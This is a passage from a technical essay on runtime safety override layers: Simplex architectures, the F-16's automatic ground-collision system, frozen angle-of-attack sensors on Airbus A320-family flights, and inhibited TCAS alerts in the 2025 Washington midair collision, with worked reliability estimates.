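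A backup can itself be hard to verify. For systems with linear equations of motion, engineers can compute a suitable backup and switching rule, but no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking each plan the backup produces while the system is running. Neither controller needs a proof. At every step:

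1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with that one and ends somewhere safe.
3. A decision module simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, and the system can then stay safe forever by repeating the last command, the module stores the sequence as its new plan. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
4. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

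The system must start with a safe plan, such as every aircraft flying in its own circle. After that, it always has one, because the module either adopts a new safe plan or continues with the rest of the old one. No harm results if the backup produces nonsense or a check runs out of time.

A module that rejected every proposal would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a "transparency" theorem. They show that the main controller's commands always take effect if every command leaves a safe way out, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

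The main test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle without colliding. The backup was a set of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks were used alone. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. In a four-aircraft case where both methods were safe, the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex only 1,600 feet, because it overrode the direct routes as little as it could.

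Margins this thin depend on accurate positions and an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues show that the module can allow for sensor noise. In a simulation of seven robots, they assumed an error of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity and computed all the places the robots might reach. The computation took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. But if an aircraft were missing from the data, the module could approve a route through it.

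### Neural Simplex: handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. The version by Phan and colleagues returns control automatically, but it requires more than the absence of a trigger, because otherwise the two controllers could keep swapping. The switch can simulate the next several steps under the main controller and return control only if no new trigger would occur, or it can wait until the system is well inside the recoverable region.

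They tested the second method on a simulated rover with a neural network as its main controller. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, from which it can stop in 20 centimetres. The backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer to the nearest obstacle than its braking distance plus 21 centimetres (41 centimetres in total at top speed). The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away.

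The rover's 32 distance sensors have enough range, at two metres, but each measures along a narrow line, leaving gaps between them. One of the 21 centimetres allows for an obstacle protruding into such a gap, and the proof assumes that none protrudes further. The simulated obstacles were discs at least half a metre across, but a thin pole might violate this assumption.

Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can access the full state. They note that software can often reconstruct a partly hidden state from past observations, but with errors. Other researchers have since studied runtime assurance under partial observation and applied Simplex to the perception software itself.

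While the backup is in control, Neural Simplex retrains the network and penalises commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. After about 71,000 training updates, the rover's network triggered the switch in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and the rover reached the target in 970, up from 865.

A second simulation modeled an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup turns the pump off, because the device cannot undo an overdose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it triggered the switch to the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs. It did not trigger the switch in any of the remaining 9,600 runs.

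That is good for the patient, but the switch's log now shows no activations, which is little evidence that the switch still works. Engineers can test the switch in a simulation by bringing back the badly trained network, but they could not do that with a patient attached to the pump.

### How the F-16 system decides to pull up

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit warning to pull up and three radio calls from an instructor in another jet could not help the unconscious pilot. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

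Auto GCAS is a Simplex design in which the unverified controller is the pilot. The backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g climb. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system works out the jet's position from satellite navigation and altitude data and compares its predicted path with an onboard digital terrain database. If the path of a recovery manoeuvre, with a safety buffer, would cut into the stored terrain, the system takes control. It gives control back as soon as the jet will clear the ground, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

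This is the same test as in the braking example, except that the recovery is a pull-up and the obstacle is a mountain. The system takes the terrain from a stored map, so it may test the recovery against the wrong piece of ground if the jet's estimated position is wrong.

The F-16's automatic recovery system also has an upper limit on its safety margin. Military pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would ruin many missions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their ratings, engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. At 400 knots, a jet covers about 310 metres in that time, so the system has little room for errors in position,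 terrain height and predicted motion.

For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which reduces nuisance activations but also protection. Using one fixed manoeuvre also limits the recoverable region, since a turn may avoid a ridge that a straight pull-up would not clear. Designs for small drones and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more manoeuvres and wait until only one is still available before using it. The F-16's designers chose a single recovery that they could verify in advance and that matched how pilots already flew.

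### Why preventing collisions ranks last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not put the jet out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

The system puts avoiding collisions last in its order of priorities, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection.

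The order also leads to a list of inhibits. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the jet is too slow or its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high. Pilots can also switch it off. Each inhibit has a good reason but leaves the jet unprotected in some cases where it needs a recovery. For example, a jet that is too slow for the manoeuvre can still be about to hit the ground, and the system then has to warn the pilot that it cannot act.

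Auto GCAS is also inhibited when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Onboard checks therefore look for failures, and the system does not intervene when they find one. Unlike a garage door, an F-16 in flight has no safe state to fall back on, so the designers chose to have the system do nothing rather than act on bad data.

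### Flight tests and the count of saves

According to Airman Magazine, the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure by the time flight testing ended in 2010. If each pull-up were an independent trial, this would rule out a failure rate above about 0.18 percent with 95 percent confidence. But pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft and navigation equipment, so they may not be independent. If each flight counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 2.9 percent.

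The tests show that the trigger can occur on a real jet and that the switch and the manoeuvre work when it does. They are weaker evidence about sensor coverage in service, because the test crews created the demands themselves, whereas an accidental dive may coincide with a navigation fault or a system that somebody has switched off.

The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS in 2014. The published counts of saves have risen since then:

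| Source | Date of count | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airman Magazine | May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Latest save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin, and all four counts come from the Air Force or the manufacturer. The laboratory's second count is in its undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and Lockheed Martin's is in *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet, but the system passed that number within six years.

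Saves are rare for any one jet. If 600 F-16s had carried the system from September 2014 to July 2020, ten saves would be about one per 350 aircraft-years. A single jet would then have about a 97 percent chance of going ten years without a save. The fleet's record is evidence about the design, but not about a loose connection in a particular aircraft.

Counting a save also requires judging what would otherwise have happened. In the 2016 case, the instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had recovered the jet until the head-up display recording settled the question. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The judgement is easy when a pilot is unconscious seconds from impact, but less so when the pilot is awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

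A count of saves also lacks a denominator. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the stalled programme in 2003, found the same flaw in the accident data that the Air Force had used to halt it. The data did not include flying hours. When Mapes added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. Judging how often Auto GCAS works requires knowing how many times it was needed and failed. Twelve saves with no misses would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Twelve saves with three misses would mean a success rate of 80 percent.

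The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. It attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to such accidents, so the system could prevent about 74 percent of the total. But the laboratory does not explain how it got the 98 percent figure, or whether the figure assumes that the system is on and has good navigation data. Supporting the figure from service experience alone would require about 150 demands without a miss. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the laboratory, says Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Block 40 and 50 versions of the F-16, which suggests few misses but does not establish how many.

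### What accident reports say about missed triggers

Auto GCAS has to record data about every recovery it starts. A missed trigger leaves no such record, so evidence of one has to come from a crash investigation. Investigators would need to establish whether the jet had the system, and whether the system was active and had valid navigation data.

On 8 December 2020, an F-16C of the Wisconsin Air National Guard crashed in a Michigan forest at night, killing the pilot. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the jet's GPS lost satellite tracking shortly after takeoff. The pilot began to realign the inertial navigation system, which tracks the jet's motion with onboard sensors, then flew into cloud and became disoriented. The jet may have entered a vertical dive and reached 600 knots. The board blamed the pilot's failure to recover from the disorientation,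 and named the degraded GPS and the pilot's fixation as contributing factors.

Auto GCAS is designed to meet this kind of demand, but the report's executive summary does not mention the system. Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's older Block 30 jets to receive it during 2020, so a Guard F-16 may or may not have had it by that December. On this evidence, we can't classify the crash as either a missed trigger or the loss of an unprotected jet.

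Three years later, another F-16 crashed into the sea off South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in cloud. The backup instrument that shows whether the jet is level also malfunctioned, and the pilot became disoriented and ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power but could not confirm it, partly because they did not have the flight recorder. The article does not mention whether the jet had Auto GCAS.

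Both crashes nevertheless point to a weakness in any system that relies on navigation data. A navigation failure can disorient the pilot and simultaneously deprive the override layer of the data it needs. The design rules would then require Auto GCAS not to act. Suppose navigation data is missing only 0.1 percent of the time, but one dangerous dive in twenty begins with a navigation failure. Auto GCAS would then be unavailable in 5 percent of the dives where it is needed.

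## Two Airbus flights with frozen angle-of-attack sensors

The F-16's ground-collision system does not intervene when its navigation data is bad, but that rule only helps if something detects the bad data. On two Airbus A320-family flights, in 2008 and 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same reading, and the flight computers kept using them. On the first flight, the stall protection did nothing while the aircraft slowed to a stall, and all seven people on board died. On the second, it pushed the nose down during a normal climb.

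### How the A320's stall protection works

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the wing *stalls*, meaning that the airflow separates from it and much of the lift disappears. A slow aircraft needs a larger angle to carry the same weight, so it flies closer to that limit.

A320 pilots steer with a sidestick that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers also restrict what the pilot can do. The low-speed protection exists because crews had stalled aircraft in spite of stall warnings, according to Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023). It has three thresholds, in rising order:

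- At *alpha prot*, the protection engages. The speed brakes retract, and the sidestick now selects an angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the aircraft at alpha prot.
- At *alpha floor*, the engines go to maximum thrust.
- *Alpha max* is the largest angle the pilot can reach, with the stick fully back. It is still below the stalling angle.

Once the protection engages, it also stops the automatic trim from moving further nose-up. The trim slowly tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail so that the pilot does not have to hold a steady force on the stick.

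The thresholds change with flap setting and Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At high altitude, an airliner starts to shake as its angle of attack increases. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that the maximum acceptable angle falls as the Mach number rises. The computers therefore lower alpha prot and alpha max as the aircraft speeds up.

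Each sensor is a small heated vane on the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. It feeds its own air data unit, and the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) receive all three values. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, describes how the ELACs compared these values at the time. They calculated the mean and rejected any unit whose value differed from it by more than a set amount. Unless they had rejected unit 1 or unit 2, they used only those two in later calculations and kept the third as a check on them.

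### Perpignan, 27 November 2008

XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 it had leased from Air New Zealand. After maintenance and repainting at Perpignan in southern France, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with fresh water. The maintenance manual requires workers to tape over the gaps around the angle-of-attack sensors before a rinse, but the French investigators, the BEA, found that the workers had not protected the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and stayed for three days. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the electrical heating warms the vane outside the fuselage but not the inside of the sensor body.

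The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before the handover. Two XL Airways pilots flew it, with an Air New Zealand pilot in the cockpit to follow the programme of checks. At about 32,000 feet, the water froze and locked vanes 1 and 2 at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, normal angles for cruising. (The BEA extracts reproduced by Albright (2016) give 3.8 degrees for vane 2.) The readings agreed with each other and fitted the flight conditions, so the crew got no warning of a blockage.

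An air traffic controller had meanwhile refused to let the crew perform manoeuvres in general airspace, and the crew began to improvise. The captain first proposed to postpone the low-speed check or drop it altogether. Then the aircraft came out of the cloud during its approach to Perpignan, and the pilots decided to do the check after all. The flight recorder gives the sequence:

| Seconds from the first stall warning | Speed in knots | Event |
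|---|---|---|
| −84 | 166 | At 4,080 feet, the captain reduces thrust to idle |
| −35 | 136 | The aircraft levels off at 3,000 feet, ready for landing |
| −21 | 123.5 | It reaches the lowest speed that crews normally select |
| −7 | 107 | It reaches the minimum speed that the protection should allow |
| 0 | 99 | The stall warning sounds |
| +10 | 100 | The computers revert to "direct law" and the automatic trim stops |
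| +37 | Below 40 | The nose points more than 50 degrees up |
| +62 | 263 | The recording ends at 340 feet, just before impact with the sea |

The stall warning came from sensor 3, which was working. So a correct reading was available on board, but the protection was using the other two sensors.

The speed display did not help the crew. It marks the speeds at which the protection should engage, which a separate pair of computers calculates from the current speed and angle of attack. The BEA found that with the angle frozen, these limits became too low and proportional to the aircraft's speed. If the frozen angle put the limit at 70 percent of the current speed, the display would show a limit of 112 knots when the aircraft was flying at 160. By the time the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, the limit would have dropped to 77, so the pilots could keep slowing down without ever reaching it.

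The missed trigger also made the stall harder to escape. Because the protection never engaged, nothing stopped the automatic trim, which moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position in the 35 seconds before the warning. The captain then applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further, and even full forward stick could not bring it down. When the computers reverted to direct law, the pilots got a message to trim by hand, but nobody touched the trim wheel.

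### A demonstration instead of a check

In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) write that the crew had been "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. Pilots demonstrating a layer expect it to work and wait for it, without allowing for the possibility of failure as they would in a check.

Air New Zealand had based its programme on a manual that Airbus test crews use before delivering an aircraft. The manual tells the crew to anticipate a malfunction of the system under test and to decide beforehand how to stop the test. It also requires a briefing for the pilots on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the lowest permitted altitude for this check as 10,000 feet, while the BEA gives the specified altitude as 14,000 feet.

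When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot answered, "just... to come right back to alpha floor activation". The crew would therefore end the manoeuvre only when the layer they were testing activated. They were at about 3,000 feet with no other plan for stopping, so their survival depended on the layer working. By contrast, when the Simplex researchers invited an audience to sabotage their software, the worst that could happen was that a rod would fall over.

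Recovering at 107 knots, whether or not the protection had engaged, would have been a better stopping rule because airspeed comes from different sensors. The aircraft slowed to that speed seven seconds before the stall warning. Recovering then might not have saved the pilots so close to the sea, with the trim already moving, but at 14,000 feet they would have had far more time to work out what was wrong.

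A "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message on a cockpit screen was also an indirect clue to the fault. One set of computers estimates the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculates it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The message appeared because the two results no longer matched. The pilots did not notice it, and if they had, they would still have had to work out that a message about weight pointed to a fault in the vanes.

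The BEA did not blame only the crew, since neither the A320 maintenance manual nor any other document available to operators contained a procedure for such check flights, and the XL Airways pilots had not been trained for them. Any test of a protective layer, however frequent, needs a way to recover that does not depend on that layer.

### Bilbao, 5 November 2014

Six years later, an A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. About eight minutes into the flight, near 19,500 feet and with an outside temperature of −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze. The recorder showed them constant at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, while Airbus's analysis gives the frozen value as 4.5 degrees. The aircraft kept climbing on autopilot.

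Shortly before 31,000 feet, the commander noticed that the band marking alpha prot on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This would be sensible if the aircraft were really at risk of stalling, but here it made things worse because a higher Mach number lowers the alpha prot threshold.

The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot, which lowered the protection's trigger point from one degree above alpha prot to alpha prot itself. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2 degrees, so the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees engaged the protection at once. The aircraft went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down and was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft hardly responded. After about 45 seconds, the commander took over and pulled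 the stick fully back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

The aircraft stayed level only while the commander held the stick more than halfway back. The pilots confirmed that the airspeed was right but found no procedure in their handbook that fitted. They reset two computers without effect. They then exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had automatically received the three angle-of-attack values.

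About a minute after the dive began, the ELACs had rejected unit 3 because its reading was too far from the other two. The fault message misleadingly named sensor 3, the one that still worked. On the technicians' advice, the crew switched off unit 3, but nothing changed, so they switched it back on. Sixteen minutes later, the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and then that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough.

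Unit 3 had already been rejected, so turning off unit 2 left the ELACs with only one unit. They changed to "alternate law", which does not include this protection. The nose-down command stopped, and the autopilot worked again. The crew had spent about 55 minutes without normal control. They landed safely 50 minutes later.

### Why the same fault had opposite effects

The trigger condition compares the measured angle of attack with a threshold. Once the vanes freeze, the measured angle no longer responds to the aircraft's actual angle of attack, so only a change in the threshold can change whether the condition is met.

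At Perpignan, the frozen readings were below alpha prot for a slow aircraft with its flaps out. The true angle rose until the wing stalled, but the measured angle did not change, so the trigger condition remained false. Near Bilbao, the true angle was harmless, but the rising Mach number lowered alpha prot below the frozen reading, so the trigger condition became true without a demand.

Frozen vanes also kept the protection from stopping as it normally would. When the vanes work, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack, and the nose-down command stops when the angle reaches its target. A frozen reading never falls, however far the nose drops. The dive can also raise the Mach number, which lowers alpha prot further and prolongs the command.

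Near Bilbao, the commander could level off because pulling the stick back selects an angle between alpha prot and alpha max, and the selected angle could still match the frozen reading. When the two matched, the computers would no longer lower the nose. If the Mach number had risen until alpha max was below the frozen reading, even full back stick would have selected too small an angle. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a safety directive from the European aviation regulator, describes this worst case, in which the pilot cannot stop the nose-down movement.

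### Why a majority vote failed

A vote among three sensors works well if only one of them is wrong and its reading differs from the others. Suppose the correct angle is 1.5 degrees and two vanes have frozen at 4.5. The mean is 3.5, which is 1 degree from each frozen reading and 2 degrees from the correct one. Whenever two of three readings agree, the third is twice as far from the mean as they are, so the ELACs will reject the correct sensor first. The two frozen readings then continue to agree, so comparing them cannot reveal the fault.

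The agreement was unsurprising because all the vanes point in nearly the same direction in steady flight, so two that freeze within minutes of each other will give similar readings. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, add that even a single frozen sensor can go unnoticed in cruise, because its reading stays close to the others until the aircraft manoeuvres.

Some invented figures show how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing on a given flight, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that at least two freeze is about

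3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million,

or one flight in 33 million. Now suppose that on one flight in a million, a single cause, such as a careless rinse, freezes two sensors together. The total becomes about 1.03 in a million, which is roughly 34 times higher, although the shared cause accounts for only about one in a hundred of a typical sensor's failures.

Better sensors of the same kind may not help much. If engineers made independent freezing ten times rarer, the independent part would fall to 3 in 10 billion, but the total would still be about one in a million. To reduce the total further, they would have to prevent the shared cause or detect its effects by other means. The true rates are uncertain. BFU received several airlines' analyses of how often sensors had produced constant values, but their methods differed and BFU did not fully understand them.

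The Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic weakness. Its MCAS software, which automatically trimmed the nose down at high angles of attack, read only one of the aircraft's two sensors. False high readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Raab and Fezans cite the 737 MAX to show why designers must not let a single failure cause a catastrophe. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and blocks MCAS if they disagree substantially. This comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, and it would miss two vanes frozen at the same angle.

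### Changes to procedures, sensors and monitoring

After the Perpignan crash, the BEA made four recommendations. According to David and Sartorius, these covered non-revenue flights, equipment qualification, the effects of changes in control law, and recovery from an approaching stall. None dealt directly with the vote among the sensors. The BEA made the equipment recommendation because manufacturers could test a sensor's watertightness in a different mounting from the one on the aircraft. The investigators considered this a loophole, though not a cause of the crash. In their own experiment, a high-pressure jet forced a little water into a sensor, enough to block it when the water froze. EASA issued a bulletin on check flights two years after the accident.

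The false trigger was also known before the Bilbao flight. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), an emergency directive, reports that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330, a larger Airbus, had jammed during a climb and set off the protection. Investigators suspected the cone-shaped plates that held the sensors. EASA required an emergency procedure for A320-family aircraft with similar plates, but told operators to remove it from the manual once they had fitted flat plates. That tied the procedure to one suspected cause, although the sensors can freeze for other reasons. Two years later, the handbook on the A321 near Bilbao had no suitable procedure.

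In December 2014, Airbus told crews to respond to such an activation by switching off two of the three air data units. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure stops a false trigger by forcing the aircraft into alternate law, which removes the protection for the rest of the flight.

Examination of the three sensors from the A321 revealed no contamination or defect that would explain the blockage, but EASA concluded that certain models made by UTC Aerospace and Sextant/Thomson seemed more vulnerable to harsh conditions than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. Its May 2015 directive required operators to replace the captain's and first officer's UTC sensors with the Thales model, but allowed one UTC model to remain in the standby position. Two different makes are less likely to share a weakness, but the ELACs normally rely on sensors 1 and 2, which would now both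 be Thales.

A software update addressed the vote more directly. A US rule in the Federal Register (2016) required ELAC standard L97+, which better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The rule covered 940 American aircraft, at an estimated $7,485 each, with deadlines from 5 to 25 months. It does not explain the detection method, but an anonymous reply in a pilots' forum thread, *A320 AOA* (Rocket3837, 2023), describes checking each sensor against the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. In that account, the aircraft goes into alternate law if two sensors are rejected, but losing only one has little effect.

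Such a check is physically plausible. In level flight, lift must equal weight, and at a given angle of attack, lift varies with the square of the speed. The Perpignan aircraft slowed from 136 to 99 knots at nearly constant altitude, so its lift coefficient had to increase by a factor of (136/99)², or about 1.9. With the flaps already out, only a larger angle of attack could produce that increase, so a constant reading had to be wrong.

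Raab and Fezans studied three cross-checks of this kind with flight data from an A320 research aircraft:

- The first calculates the angle from the aircraft's attitude and its motion relative to the ground.
- The second works backwards from speed, measured acceleration and a model of the wing's lift.
- The third tests whether the reading changes at a rate that fits the aircraft's motion.

All three use instruments inside the aircraft, where ice cannot reach them, although the second also needs air pressure measurements. Each can raise false alarms. The first, for example, does not account for wind, so an updraught of 4 metres per second would make it wrong by about 1 degree at 230 metres per second and by more than 3 degrees at a landing speed of 70 metres per second. Near Bilbao, a difference of only 0.3 degrees was enough to trigger the protection.

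A false alarm in the cross-check can also be dangerous, because rejecting good sensors can remove the stall protection when the crew needs it. Airbus and the Delft University of Technology worked on this problem from 2022 to 2024 in a research project described in EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems*. EASA notes that recent incidents had shown that common causes could still affect two or more air data measurements and escape existing checks. The project sought ways to detect such failures without making normal law less available.

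The ELACs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the vanes, even when all three sensors read correctly. In November 2025, Airbus and EASA ordered the replacement of certain units of a later standard, L104, because intense solar radiation might corrupt their data and cause the elevators to move without a command, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025).

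## The 2025 Washington collision and alerts switched off at low altitude

An override layer can also fail to act when all its sensors work, because it has been deliberately inhibited. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's collision-avoidance system had detected the helicopter and warned the pilots about 20 seconds earlier, but it gave them no escape manoeuvre because it withholds such instructions close to the ground.

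### How TCAS II works

The jet carried TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. US law has required it on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the system sends a radio signal, called an interrogation, once a second. The transponder on any nearby aircraft automatically replies by radio with that aircraft's altitude. The system calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and the closing speed from a series of replies.

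The trigger condition depends mainly on time. A presentation by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a horizontal test that divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Aircraft two nautical miles apart and closing at 240 knots are 30 seconds apart. The result is misleading when aircraft converge slowly. At 10 knots, an aircraft only 600 feet away still appears to be 36 seconds away, so the system uses a fixed distance at low closing speeds. A vertical test estimates when the two aircraft will reach the same altitude. The system issues its strongest alert only if both tests are met.

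TCAS II has two levels of alert. A *traffic advisory* prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, with a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display. A *resolution advisory* instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Airlines teach pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone but to obey a resolution advisory immediately, as Wagner (2026) explained to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

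The override therefore depends on the pilot, who acts as the backup controller while TCAS II acts as the monitor. Training determines how the pilot arbitrates between conflicting instructions. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, taught its crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicted an air traffic controller. The danger of leaving that conflict unresolved was clear in 2002, when 71 people died in a collision over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions.

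Pilots often do not follow collision-avoidance instructions. The Air Current reports FAA figures showing that pilots comply with 65 percent of instructions to climb and 70 percent of instructions to descend, and comply much less often near the ground. The resulting failure rates of 35 and 30 percent are at least three times the one in ten that HSE usually assumes. They may overstate the problem in real emergencies, since some pilots may have ignored an alert because they could see that the other aircraft was no threat.

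### Twenty seconds with a traffic advisory

The jet was descending towards runway 33 in the dark, and the helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter's transponder was responding to interrogations. The traffic advisory came within the system's specifications and stayed active until the collision.

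The spoken alert was of little use to the pilots because they were busy with the landing, it did not include the helicopter's position, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre at that stage. Based on the recorder data, they appear to have noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

At higher altitudes, a traffic advisory becomes a resolution advisory if the threat grows, but TCAS II blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground in a descent and below 1,100 feet in a climb. The gap between these limits keeps the block from switching on and off repeatedly when an aircraft flies near 1,000 feet. The collision happened at about 278 feet above sea level, far below both limits.

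Homendy told Congress that the system had operated as designed but was ineffective because of its activation criteria and inhibit altitudes. In the five-step chain, a demand arose and the sensors registered it, but the inhibit kept the monitor from passing an instruction to the pilots. Even a perfect test of the jet's equipment before takeoff would have found no faults.

On a typical three-degree approach, an airliner drops below 900 feet, where resolution advisories are inhibited, about 2.8 nautical miles before touchdown. At 130 knots, it then flies for about 78 seconds without them. The Air Current notes that the airspace around airports also has the highest risk of a midair collision.

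The helicopter had no collision-avoidance system of its own. Its pilots had tablets, probably strapped to their thighs, that could display nearby traffic. The pilots were unlikely to be looking at them while flying low with night-vision goggles, and the tablets' sound did not reach their helmets.

### Why the alerts stop near the ground

In the 1970s and 1980s, transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting beside the runway. If alerts had stayed on at low altitude, TCAS II might have ordered a landing crew to climb away from a parked aircraft. False alerts can also be triggered by an airliner on a parallel approach or a helicopter whose pilots can see the jet and are keeping clear of it. The designers of TCAS II accepted some missed alerts at low altitude in return for fewer false ones.

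False triggers near the ground can do more harm than a wasted manoeuvre. A landing aircraft is slow and may not be able to climb quickly enough to follow an instruction, and an instruction to descend is more dangerous still. The Air Current also mentions studies indicating that pilots comply more often when nuisance alerts are rarer.

The control tower in Washington had a similar problem. Its conflict alert began sounding before the collision, and roughly six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew about the jet. But the same alert could be heard during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the preceding half hour. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are nuisances.

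A hypothetical example shows when a lower inhibit would be worthwhile. Suppose that in 100 million landings, one real demand arises below 900 feet, and a resolution advisory would prevent the collision 60 percent of the time. Suppose the system would also issue a false advisory on one landing in a thousand, or 100,000 times. Removing the inhibit would prevent 0.6 collisions on average, so it would save lives overall only if fewer than one in about 167,000 false advisories led to an equally deadly accident.

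Better sensing would make the inhibit harder to justify, even if each false advisory remained just as dangerous. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, reduces nuisance alerts on aeroplanes by 65 percent, according to The Air Current. If the same reduction applied near the ground, the 100,000 false advisories would fall to 35,000, and the break-even rate would rise to one in about 58,000.

Nobody adjusted the inhibit as transponders improved. The designers of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, kept the same altitudes so that crews used to TCAS II would not have to learn new ones. There was also little pressure to change them, because the 2025 accident was the first midair collision involving a US commercial airliner since the 1993 requirement took effect.

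The inhibit also makes it harder to see how often the layer is needed. Ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport from April 2023 to March 2025, but this count excludes encounters in which the inhibit blocked the advisory. Separate radar data show that helicopters on the two routes along the river came within 500 feet of an airliner 5.6 times a month on average. The FAA had the radar data before the accident but had not used them to track such encounters.

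### Simulations of the same encounter

The investigators simulated the encounter with different equipment on the two aircraft. One of the systems used ADS-B, in which aircraft determine their positions by satellite navigation and broadcast them at least once a second. Sending these broadcasts is called ADS-B Out, and receiving them is called ADS-B In. The jet had only ADS-B Out.

| Simulated change | Result |
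|---|---|
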